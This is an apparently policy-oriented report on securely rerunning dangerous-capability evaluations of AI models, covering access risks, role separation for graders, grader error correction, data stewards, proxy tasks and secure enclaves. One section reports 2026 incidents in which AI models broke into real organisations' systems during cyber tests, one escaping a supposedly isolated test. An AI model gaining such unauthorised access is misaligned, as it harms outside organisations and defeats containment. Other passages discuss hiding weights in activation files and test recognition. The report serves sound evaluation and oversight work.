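| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive material | Reading the internals, training data, evaluation data | Staff training, duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | A thief uses an evaluator's login | Computing infrastructure | Hardware security keys |
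| Access persistence | A login still works after the evaluation ends | Changing the internals, connected tools, computing infrastructure | Automatic expiry |

The Access–Risk Matrix rates these risks for each kind of access an evaluator might receive. The report's summary refers to six kinds of access and its main text to seven, while the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A rating is high if the access is a primary means of carrying out the attack, medium if it clearly makes the attack easier, and low if it contributes indirectly. The ratings don't measure probability, so a risk rated high could still be rare.

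The authors developed the matrix in three online workshops between October and December 2025, with contributions from 39 experts, including some from AI developers. They did the work "with the support of Google", financial or otherwise, but say the report doesn't necessarily represent the company's views. Google has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The authors argue for meaningful outside testing, but their matrix covers only the risks of giving access, not the risks of giving too little. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical.

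Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, and that sending prompts and seeing evaluation results are among the least risky overall. These findings support giving a second team black-box access and plenty of information about the original test.

The matrix is less convincing on hazardous outputs. It rates evaluation data low for weaponisation, with the explanation that a developer's threat models could help attackers choose targets. That seems too low for a biology transcript that contains working answers. The experts were mainly considering how to protect the model, and they might have rated the same material quite differently if they had considered the people an attack could harm.

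Some of the recommended controls could make reproduction harder. A contract might require an evaluator to destroy its data when the work ends, but then nobody could rescore its transcripts. The developer and evaluator could instead agree to delete the working copies and keep one sealed, hashed copy. The evaluator's accounts can expire automatically without preventing later reruns, as long as the developer keeps the checkpoint and issues new accounts.

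The manifest helps detect manipulation of the frozen model. A team that needs to fine-tune the model should work on a copy, and the developer should afterwards recompute the original's hash and check it against the manifest.

### Tests that reached real systems

Hurel and colleagues deliberately focused on people who exploit access or make mistakes with it, and left out misbehaviour by the models. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into real outside systems during cyber tests.

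After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

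All six runs involved test environments belonging to Irregular, the outside security company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models' usual filters and monitoring were off, although their refusal training was still in place. Anthropic pointed out that running a model without its normal safeguards is safe only if something else contains it, which applies to any dangerous-capability test.

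Irregular's tests of other developers' models had also led to incidents. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a Meta model broke into another company's systems after a similar configuration error. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular now regards the breaches in its tests of all four developers' models as a single issue. Constantin argues that the breaches were therefore mainly a failure of supplier management. The attack on Hugging Face was different because OpenAI's models broke out of a test that was supposed to be isolated.

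Incidents can also involve government testers. Willison (2026) summarises an OpenAI post from August that covers one incident involving UK AISI and another involving Irregular.

Outsiders have struggled to establish what happened. In early August, Martin (2026) asked Irregular whether the problem had affected other clients, and the company declined to answer (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had already told the relevant developers in late July. Woodward, a critic quoted in The Record, said of Irregular's public explanation that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access during tests.

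Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, about one in 23,500, but four of the six came from the same task, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company. If a second team had rerun that task unchanged on a machine with the same faulty connection, the model could easily have attacked the same company again. Freezing a test environment preserves its mistakes, so someone has to check its isolation before every rerun.

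Each additional test site is another place where containment can fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each site had an independent 2% chance of a serious failure each year. The chance of at least one such failure in a year would be about 10% with five sites and about 18% with ten. The risk would grow in much the same way with any small probability.

Sending every team to one contractor reduces the number of sites, but a single mistake can affect every developer that uses the contractor, as happened with Irregular. Sharing a contractor also makes a reproduction less independent, because both teams may inherit the same fault. A reasonable compromise would be a few well-guarded sites where different teams bring their own staff and harnesses. Before each test, someone who didn't build the environment should confirm that the machines can't reach the internet, and someone should watch the logs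 during the test. Anthropic says both precautions would have helped reveal its problem sooner.

Some reproductions need less protection. A model that only answers written biology questions, without tools, can't break into another company's network, so the main danger is that someone leaks the answers.

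## How can a test be rerun while few people read its outputs?

Most of the work in rerunning a dangerous-capability test doesn't require anyone to read what the model wrote. The people who load the model, start the runs and do the statistics can work with hashes, error codes and grades. Only the experts who judge whether an answer would work need to read it. If the teams divide the jobs this way, a second team can check a result while only a handful of people read anything dangerous.

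### Six jobs

A hypothetical biology test with 200 private tasks and five attempts at each would produce 1,000 transcripts. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Role | Sees | Doesn't see | The log records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight holder | The model's files and the load on its servers | Questions, answers, grades | Hash of the checkpoint, every login, tokens used |
| Task owner | Questions, grading rules, reports of broken tasks | Answers | Hash of the task set, everyone who opened it |
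| Operator | Settings, error messages, token counts | The text of questions and answers | Every run, including abandoned ones |
| Cleared graders | Questions, grading rules, the transcripts assigned to them | The automatic grades, each other's grades, the running total | Every transcript opened, each grade and the reason for it |
| Statistician | Grades listed by task number | All text, and the key that links numbers to questions | Every version of the analysis |
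| Release checker | Everything proposed for publication, and the transcripts behind it if necessary | Transcripts unrelated to the proposed release | Every item released or refused, and why |

Before the run, the weight holder loads the helpful-only model and logs its hash so both teams can compare it with the manifest. The task owner supplies the questions in an encrypted file that only the harness and the graders can open. The operator then starts the 1,000 attempts. If an attempt stops at its token limit, the operator sees the error but not the partial answer. The harness encrypts each transcript as soon as the attempt ends.

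An automatic grader, which can be another AI model, scores all the transcripts inside the same restricted environment. Sending them to an outside company's API for grading would take them out of that environment. The cleared graders read a sample on machines that don't let them copy or print. They aren't shown the scores given by the automatic grader or their colleagues, because those could influence their own. The statistician analyses a table that identifies tasks only by number, and the release checker decides what can leave the environment.

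If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the second team has to trust that the developer's staff don't read the questions and answers, unless secure hardware can prevent it. An operator who can't read transcripts won't notice that a task's instructions contain the wrong file name, as happened in the institutes' joint cyber exercise. To catch such errors, the harness should count refusals, tool errors and empty answers, and a cleared grader should read perhaps 20 trial transcripts before the full run.

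AI testers already use parts of this arrangement. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used two biological design tests from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. Dyno had not published the tests' sequences or objectives. On one test, Anthropic ran the model and sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them with the rubric it had used for 57 human participants. On the other, the model could submit its predictions to Dyno's server only once. Anthropic held the model's weights in both tests, and Dyno did the grading.

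Hurel and colleagues recommend the general principles behind such a division, including giving people only the access their job requires and ending it after a set time. They assign each security control to the developer, the evaluator or both. The full six-way split, with an operator who can't read the transcripts, is pieced together from these practices and from how health researchers handle patient records. It does not describe an existing AI testing programme.

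### Keeping the second team independent

The two teams can share a weight holder and a task owner. The second team should have its own operator, graders and statistician, and the developer shouldn't choose the graders for both teams, or the same mistake could appear in both scores.

Each team should lock its grades, for example by publishing a hash of them, before it sees the other's. If the scores differ, the graders can then exchange a batch of transcripts and score them blind. The statisticians can exchange their coded tables more freely, because rerunning an analysis doesn't require hazardous text.

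If two 20-person teams each had four graders and shared one release checker, only nine people could read hazardous answers, instead of all 40 team members.

The release checker is the hardest person to appoint because the developer may want to withhold an embarrassing result. Both teams should therefore agree on the choice. The checker should be able to remove dangerous details from a report but not change the score, and should give a reason for every refusal to release information.

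### Correcting the automatic grader

Suppose the automatic grader marks 120 of the 1,000 transcripts as successes, or 12%. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it recognises 90% of real successes. Its specificity is 0.95, meaning that it rejects 95% of real failures. If the true success rate is *t*, the observed rate *r* is

*r* = *sensitivity* × *t* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *t*)

The first part is the real successes that the grader recognises, and the rest is the failures that it wrongly passes. Solving for the true rate gives

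*t* = (*r* + *specificity* − 1) / (*sensitivity* + *specificity* − 1)

which here is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 8.2%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem when a disease is rare.

| | Real success | Real failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded as success | 74 | 46 | 120 |
| Graded as failure | 8 | 872 | 880 |
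| Total | 82 | 918 | 1,000 |

Nearly four in ten of the apparent successes are false. The grader correctly labels 95% of failures, but failures so outnumber successes that the remaining 5% make up a large share of the apparent successes. The corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.98, the same 12% would mean a true rate of 11.4%. At 0.90 the true rate would be 2.5%, and at 0.88 it would be zero, with every apparent success a mistake.

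False successes distort pass@k even more. If the model couldn't solve any of the 200 tasks and the grader's mistakes were independent, each task would still have a 23% chance of at least one false success in five attempts. The grader would therefore mark about 45 tasks as solved.

The team can learn the grader's error rates only by having experts read some of the same transcripts, and a purely random sample is a poor choice. A random sample of 100 transcripts would contain only about eight real successes. If the grader had recognised seven of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 47% to almost 100%. The sample would also contain only about 12 transcripts that the grader had marked as successes, too few for a good estimate of how many were marked wrongly.

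It is better to read all 120 apparent successes and a random sample of the 880 apparent failures. If the experts confirm 74 of the successes and find one missed success in a sample of 100 failures, there are probably about nine missed successes among all 880. That makes roughly 83 real successes, or 8.3% of the 1,000 outputs.

The experts read every apparent success but only some of the apparent failures, and the statistician has to allow for this. Treating the 220 transcripts as one random sample would give a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 68%, and the formula would then produce a success rate of −29%.

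If the experts read 100 apparent failures and found one missed success, the 95% interval for the share of missed successes would be about 0.03% to 5.4%. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 7.4% to 12.2%, even if the experts made no mistakes. If they read 300 apparent failures and found three missed successes, the range would shrink to roughly 7.6% to 10%. A developer that wants to show its model can't do something has to pay particular attention to missed successes, and the only way to find them is for the few cleared people to read more.

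Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow, because the five attempts at a task aren't independent. If the grading rules for a task contain an error, the automatic grader will probably make the same mistake all five times. The sample of failures should therefore cover as many tasks as possible. The second team should also remeasure the error rates on its own transcripts, even if it uses the same grading software.

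Experts make mistakes too, so at least two should read each sampled transcript. In their reporting standard, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe their human graders and grading process, and to report how often the graders agreed. If a model did the grading, developers should report whether anyone compared its grades with those of humans or other automatic graders. A team can usually publish all of this without releasing any hazardous text.

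### What can leave the room

Suppose the model solved 24 of the 200 tasks at least once. The total could be any number from 0 to 200, so publishing it conveys at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Publishing a list of the solved tasks conveys up to 200 bits. If a reader already knows that the total is 24, about 2^102 lists are still possible, so the list could convey up to about 102 more bits.

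Bits are an imperfect measure of hazard because they measure the amount of information regardless of its subject. A single bit could be very dangerous if a capable group learned from it that an approach they were unsure about would work. All 200 results may be nearly useless to someone who doesn't have the questions. A long transcript contains far more information than either, but much of it may be harmless explanation. Counting bits can help a team limit how much information leaves the restricted environment, but someone who understands the subject still has to judge the danger.

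Health researchers have long experience of checking results before release. A trusted research environment is a secure computer system where approved researchers analyse patient records without taking copies away. Many British ones follow the Five Safes, a framework that covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs. Before a table leaves the system, a trained checker looks for small counts that could identify a patient, including any that someone could work out by subtracting one table from another.

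OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing English GP records, keeps researchers further from the data. Researchers write their code using made-up records, and the system runs it on the real ones. They see summary results rather than individual records. Trained checkers review any results the researchers want to release, and a public log lists the code that ran. The operator and statistician in the AI test could work in much the same way, and a second team could run the first team's analysis code without seeing the text.

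AI testers could also borrow the rule about small counts. If a report gives a 100% score for a category with three tasks, it reveals the result of each task. Requiring at least ten tasks per category would reduce this problem. A record of past releases would help the checker spot numbers that become revealing when combined.

The comparison has limits, because health-data checkers mainly try to protect patients' identities, and much of what they check is numerical. A minimum-count rule doesn't help with a sentence that describes how a model got past a difficult step. Teams could agree in advance on a numbers-only template that a checker can approve quickly, and have a cleared expert read any free text.

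### A tester that knows the secrets

Approved readers from many organisations can read patient records and biology transcripts, but grading answers about nuclear weapons may require a government clearance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, has formally partnered with Anthropic since February 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

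In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic said it ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gave the company only "high-level metrics and guidance", and Anthropic didn't publish the results. The company could use that guidance to design safeguards, but it presumably couldn't check how NNSA graded individual answers.

After a year of testing, NNSA shared with Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that flags worrying conversations with Claude.

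NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other all their data, because some of NNSA's was classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. They instead tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. A second team could use the same approach to test an automatic grader before it gets permission to read real transcripts.

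The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, so a set of 300 would contain only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still flag none of those 80 about one time in 20. On real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. An automatic grader could also raise more false alarms than expected if a team measures its specificity on tidy examples and then uses it on messier transcripts.

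Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon "security theater" in the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear*. She argues that the classifier is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model might combine public information into something sensitive. But outsiders can't tell how often Claude has done this, because the results are unpublished.

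The arrangement also depends on the company's relations with the government. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the technology after a dispute about military uses of Claude. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, published in July 2026, has no nuclear section, but that doesn't show that the testing had ended.

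NNSA's approach protects secrets well, but a second team would probably have to be inside the government too. Two of the Energy Department's national laboratories could run the test separately, each with its own graders, and publish only whether their conclusions agreed. The laboratories helped build the classifier, so they already have some of the expertise. This is only a suggestion, and NNSA is not known to do it.

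### A steward for restricted data

Biologists created a more open arrangement for a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. In computer-based studies, researchers from Microsoft and other organisations found that AI tools could design altered versions of toxins such as ricin that got past the screening software used by DNA-synthesis companies. The researchers worked confidentially with partners for ten months on ways to test and repair the software, and delayed publication until the repairs were in wide use.

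Other scientists still needed the data and code to check the work. Before submitting the paper, the researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the researchers settled on tiered access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit.

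Anyone who wants the restricted material tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do with it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Access is tiered, from low-risk summaries to sensitive technical data and the most critical software. Approved users sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms.

IBBIS can also declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft and its partners gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for permanent storage and access. These provisions would suit AI transcripts, because a dispute might arise years after the evaluator's contract has ended and its staff have moved on.

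The researchers had a restricted channel ready when their paper came out, unlike the bird-flu researchers in 2012. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information. Microsoft's account describes how the system should work but doesn't report how many scientists have applied, how long decisions take, or whether anyone has repeated the study. It is therefore good evidence that a journal will accept such an arrangement, but weaker evidence that outsiders can use it easily.

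IBBIS mainly controls who gets the material and which tier they can see. It doesn't split the work so that, say, a statistician can help without seeing hazardous data. An AI institute could combine the two approaches by giving a steward the encrypted transcripts, grades and analysis code, and letting approved teams apply for the parts they need. That would work for reanalysis, but for a full reproduction the developer would still have to provide the model, since it's unlikely to deposit its weights with a small nonprofit.

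### Harmless stand-ins

Teams can avoid many of these precautions by using proxy tasks, which involve harmless material but require some of the same abilities as dangerous work. In one of Dyno's tests, the models predicted which altered versions of a virus's protein shell would assemble correctly. This type of virus doesn't cause disease, and doctors use it to deliver gene therapy. A second team could read all the answers without a clearance, although Dyno would still want to keep the sequences private to prevent contamination.

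The proxy may not measure the dangerous ability. Anthropic describes Dyno's tests as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". A low score is reassuring only if the attack requires the skill being tested, in which case a model that lacks the skill can't do that part of the attack unaided. A high score shows much less, because the attack has other steps.

The Opus 5 tests show another way that proxies can mislead. On the protein-shell test, Opus 5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger in biology. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts, one of which produced 17 unranked designs and the other none, because the model got stuck checking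 its own work.

This experiment was very small, with one run of Mythos 5 and two of Opus 5. But the longer project was harmless too, so the danger of the subject can't explain why the shorter test gave a different impression. The length of the task probably mattered more. A team that wants to avoid hazardous outputs should therefore try to choose a harmless task that is as long and complex as the dangerous work and requires the same scientific skill.

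A model's performance on a harmless task will sometimes differ from its performance on a dangerous one. If the developer has removed dangerous biology from the training data, the model could do well on harmless viruses and badly on dangerous ones. The opposite could happen if the harmless task needs an unusual technique that an attacker wouldn't use.

Evaluators could check a proxy by running it on several models alongside a small set of real tasks, with cleared graders scoring the real ones. If models that did better on the proxy also did better on the real tasks, outside teams could rely more on the proxy. They could then rerun 200 harmless tasks openly and reserve the restricted environment for perhaps 20 real ones. The relationship might not hold for the next model, so evaluators would have to recheck it from time to time.

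### Too few graders, and one who disagrees

Real tasks still need graders who know the subject well enough to tell a workable answer from one that only sounds plausible. In the invented biology test, graders must read 420 transcripts, made up of 120 apparent successes and 300 apparent failures. If two graders each spend 20 minutes on every transcript, the grading takes 280 hours, or 70 hours per person for a team of four. The second team then needs four more people with the same knowledge, enough free time, and no recent work for the developer, and a narrow field may not have eight suitable people.

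A shared register of vetted experts, run by someone other than the developers, would make graders easier to find. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes criteria for identifying legitimate users and ways to verify them. It covers access to biological design software, but a register of graders would need similar checks. An expert could work for different teams on different models, as long as nobody graded the same model for more than one team.

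Teams can also save specialists' time, and limit what each person sees, by dividing the grading. An ordinary laboratory biologist could mark the routine parts of an answer, while a specialist reads only the step that few people understand. But every part can look correct while the whole procedure fails, so a few specialists still have to read some complete answers.

When only a few people read the outputs, each one's opinion counts for a lot, but it is hard for a grader to dispute the published conclusion. The evidence is in transcripts the grader can't quote, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid any mention of the disagreement. The developer may also decide who gets the next grading contract, so a grader who expects to lose work by objecting may say nothing.

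The contract should therefore name a cleared person outside the developer to whom any grader can complain, and the developer should have no power to remove a complaining grader from the register. Graders should also be able to add written objections to the log, and nobody should be able to edit those entries afterwards. The release checker could remove hazardous details from an objection before publication, but the public report should still mention it. McCaslin and colleagues already ask developers to describe notable disagreements about how to interpret results.

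For example, the report might say that one of the four graders considered another 15 answers usable. An attacker would learn almost nothing from that, but other readers would learn that the success rate might be 9.8% instead of 8.3%, which could matter if the threshold for stronger safeguards were 9%. The second team's graders could then score those 15 answers mixed in with others, so that they didn't know which were disputed. If the two teams still disagreed, they could take the transcripts to a confidential panel like the one proposed for NeurIPS.

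## What can secure hardware and cryptography guarantee?

When an outside team runs its questions on a developer's servers, confidential computing lets the team check some things it would otherwise have to take on trust. It keeps the model's weights and the questions private fairly well. It can't identify which outputs are hazardous, so someone still has to read them.

### When each side needs the other's secrets

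Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem formally. The model's owner and the evaluator each have a private set, *P*ₘ and *P*ₑ, which contains whatever they want to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, *R*ₘ and *R*ₑ, which contains whatever they need from the other for the test to go ahead. There is a privacy problem if

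*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ or *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

which means that one side needs something the other wants to hide. If both overlaps exist, there is a mutual privacy problem.

A model's owner usually wants to hide its architecture and training methods as well as its weights, although knowing the architecture and training methods can help an evaluator interpret a result. The evaluator often wants to hide its scoring method as well as its questions, because a developer that knows how a score is calculated can raise it without changing the model's ability. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's cars, which recognised the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel.

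The owner needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, not the questions themselves. It usually gets this assurance by watching what the evaluator does, which reveals the questions. But the definition counts an assurance as a kind of information. If the owner can get the assurance without watching, *R*ₘ no longer overlaps with *P*ₑ, which solves half of the problem.

Some companies promise not to keep customers' data, but outside testers can't easily verify this. For that reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

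One objection is that developers know their own models best and can't help an evaluator whose methods they can't see. Anthropic said after an early audit by METR (then called ARC) that it could have helped more if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more information about the model. The objection is also weaker for a reproduction, because the second team is repeating a known set-up and can use harmless practice questions when asking for help.

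### From agreed code to an agreed result

An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory, so the machine's owner and administrators can't read it, and neither can the main operating system. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can use one for a test. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code, including the serving software, the harness and the rule for what may leave.
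2. The enclave starts up. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the chip signs the resulting list of hashes. This signed list is the attestation.
3. Each party checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with those of the agreed code. It also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
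4. If everything matches, the developer releases the key to its weights and the evaluator releases the key to its questions, in a form that only this enclave can use.
5. The test runs, the agreed result leaves, and the enclave shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

The parties can skip the separate keys in step 4 and send their files directly to the enclave over an encrypted connection, as participants did in the largest pilot so far. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the version with keys, in which a key service decrypts a file only for an enclave with the right attestation.

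A hash is useful in step 3 only if the parties know which source code produced it. They can be sure of this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published code gets exactly the same file. Otherwise they can tell that some fixed program is running, but not what it does.

Agreeing on code is awkward when it contains trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side hide the sensitive parts and that a program check that the hidden lines call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator might then learn that the hidden lines multiply and add matrices, but not the order of those operations, which is often the valuable part.

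Step 4 also helps prevent selective reporting. The developer can't decrypt the questions without the evaluator's key, so the evaluator knows how many times anyone has run them. The party that hosts the enclave can still switch it off, so both sides should log runs that end early.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small 2024 trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's secret questions.

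The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and most of the rest was spent writing and approving the code. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say instead that running the evaluation took "under two hours". The model was tiny, so neither figure is much of a guide to how long a full-sized test would take.

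In the trial, the evaluator could still see the model's architecture, and Anthropic could still see the evaluation code, though not the questions. The model and the questions were both public, so nobody had to trust the system with anything valuable.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested the model on reserved prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*,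 neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

| | 2024 trial | June 2026 demonstration | August 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Task | Five rows of biology questions | Recording the model's internal activations | Private prompts about harmful content |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 GPU, AMD processor | Eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs | One NVIDIA H100 GPU, Intel processor |
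| Real secrets at stake | None | None in the weights | Weights and prompts |
| Main finding | Agreeing on the code took far longer than running it | Recording activations is feasible but slower | Two organisations will trust an enclave with real secrets |

The August pilot was an important step, but it was neither a reproduction nor a dangerous-capability test. AILuminate mainly tests safeguards, by measuring whether a model gives unacceptable answers to harmful requests. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method, not about Gemini. The report also lists the prompt collection as version 1.0 and the hazard criteria as version 1.4 without explaining the difference, which a second team would need to know.

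The security also fell short of the ideal. Nobody outside Google could inspect all the code, because some of it was proprietary and rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

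Google therefore owned the model, ran the data centre and checked the attestation. The system gives evaluators good reason to believe that their prompts won't slip into Google's training data by accident, but an evaluator that suspected Google of deliberately looking at them would still depend on Google at several points. Isaac and colleagues write that the system can "cryptographically verify" that each side's data stays private. That claim is too strong given the limitations listed in the technical report. A later pilot could use another company's cloud and have each evaluator check the attestation itself.

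NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 2026) announced a research agreement on methods for testing AI systems when the model, data or questions have to stay confidential, including for national security. Its examples are measurements of AI's effect on workers and productivity, and it includes no commitment to test any particular model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have put in place.

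### Looking inside a hidden model

Enclaves could also let an outside team study a model's activations without receiving its weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, discussed how to secure this access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at ICML 2026, goes into more detail. It combines an enclave with controls on how much data can leave and a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements of the model's internals without the raw weights. It offers three setups so that a developer can choose whom to trust with what. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for production, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

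In June 2026, the Brussels think tank Pour Demain showed that part of this works on a model of realistic size. It ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, and recorded the model's activations with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the work in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for Tinfoil, the company whose platform hosted the demonstration.

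The hardware protection increased GLM-5.1's running time by 6.7% in ordinary use and by 33.4% with the tool that records activations. The difference comes from the encrypted link between the main processor and the GPU. Normally, the software saves the hundreds of instructions needed to produce a token and replays them with a single command. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one by one, and encryption delays each of them.

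Those percentages don't include the slowdown from the tool itself, which is larger. In timings that seem to come from a second model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool (3.5 times as long), and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the hardware protection. McCann-Sayles and Verma think the tool could avoid some of this slowdown by using the slow method only for the layers it needs to record.

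GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the demonstration couldn't show whether the system would stop a dishonest evaluator from taking secret ones. Activation files are large enough to hide weights in. If a model has 80 layers and produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token, the activations for a 1,000-token answer take up about 1.3 gigabytes. If the evaluator's code secretly copied weights into files of that size, about 1,600 of them could hold all the weights of a trillion-parameter model. A better rule would release only a short summary, such as one score per answer for signs that the model recognised the test.

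### What the signature proves about the model

An attestation can help prove that the developer used the files in the manifest, but it mainly covers software, and the weights are often loaded afterwards as data. The agreed code therefore has to hash the weights as they load and attach that hash to the result. The second team can then check that both tests used the same weights and had the filters off.

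Proving that customers get the same model would require running the commercial service in an enclave too. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft already offers something similar on Azure, with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. The paper is about grant applications, but someone testing an AI model could use the same kind of policy to compare the tested model with the one on sale.

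Security updates complicate later reruns. If the chip maker fixes a flaw in its firmware six months after the first test, the second team has to choose between the original version, which is no longer safe, and a new version with a different hash. A sensible protocol would freeze the weights, harness and serving software, allow updates to the lower layers, and include a few harmless questions to check that the updates haven't changed the model's answers.

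### Who gets to see the answers?

An enclave restricts hazardous outputs only if its release rule restricts them. The technical report's diagram of the August pilot shows only overall results leaving the enclave, but in the actual AILuminate test, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses. The enclave kept the responses from Google but let AVERI read all of them. If two teams used the same rule with a helpful-only model and a biology test, the enclave would give any working answers to the evaluator's staff.

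The parties could instead put an AI grader inside the enclave and release only the total. This would protect the outputs best, but nobody could correct the grader's mistakes, and in the earlier worked example nearly four in ten apparent successes were false. A better compromise is for the enclave to encrypt each transcript so that only named, cleared graders can open it, though it can't stop a grader from remembering an answer or photographing the screen.

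Limiting how much data can leave protects the weights from theft far better than it protects the public from hazardous outputs. A thousand transcripts of 10 kilobytes each total 10 megabytes, or 1/200,000 of the size of a two-terabyte model, so smuggling out the weights at that rate would take a very long time. But a dangerous set of instructions could easily fit in a single 10-kilobyte transcript.

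Hiding the evaluator's work from the developer also prevents the developer from monitoring how the model is used, which developers normally do. A dishonest evaluator could submit questions from a real weapons project and call them a test. The agreed code can limit the number of questions, but it can't check whether they are legitimate. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. For a biology test, the intermediary could approve the questions before the run, although a developer may not want to give up that control.

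### Chip makers and side channels

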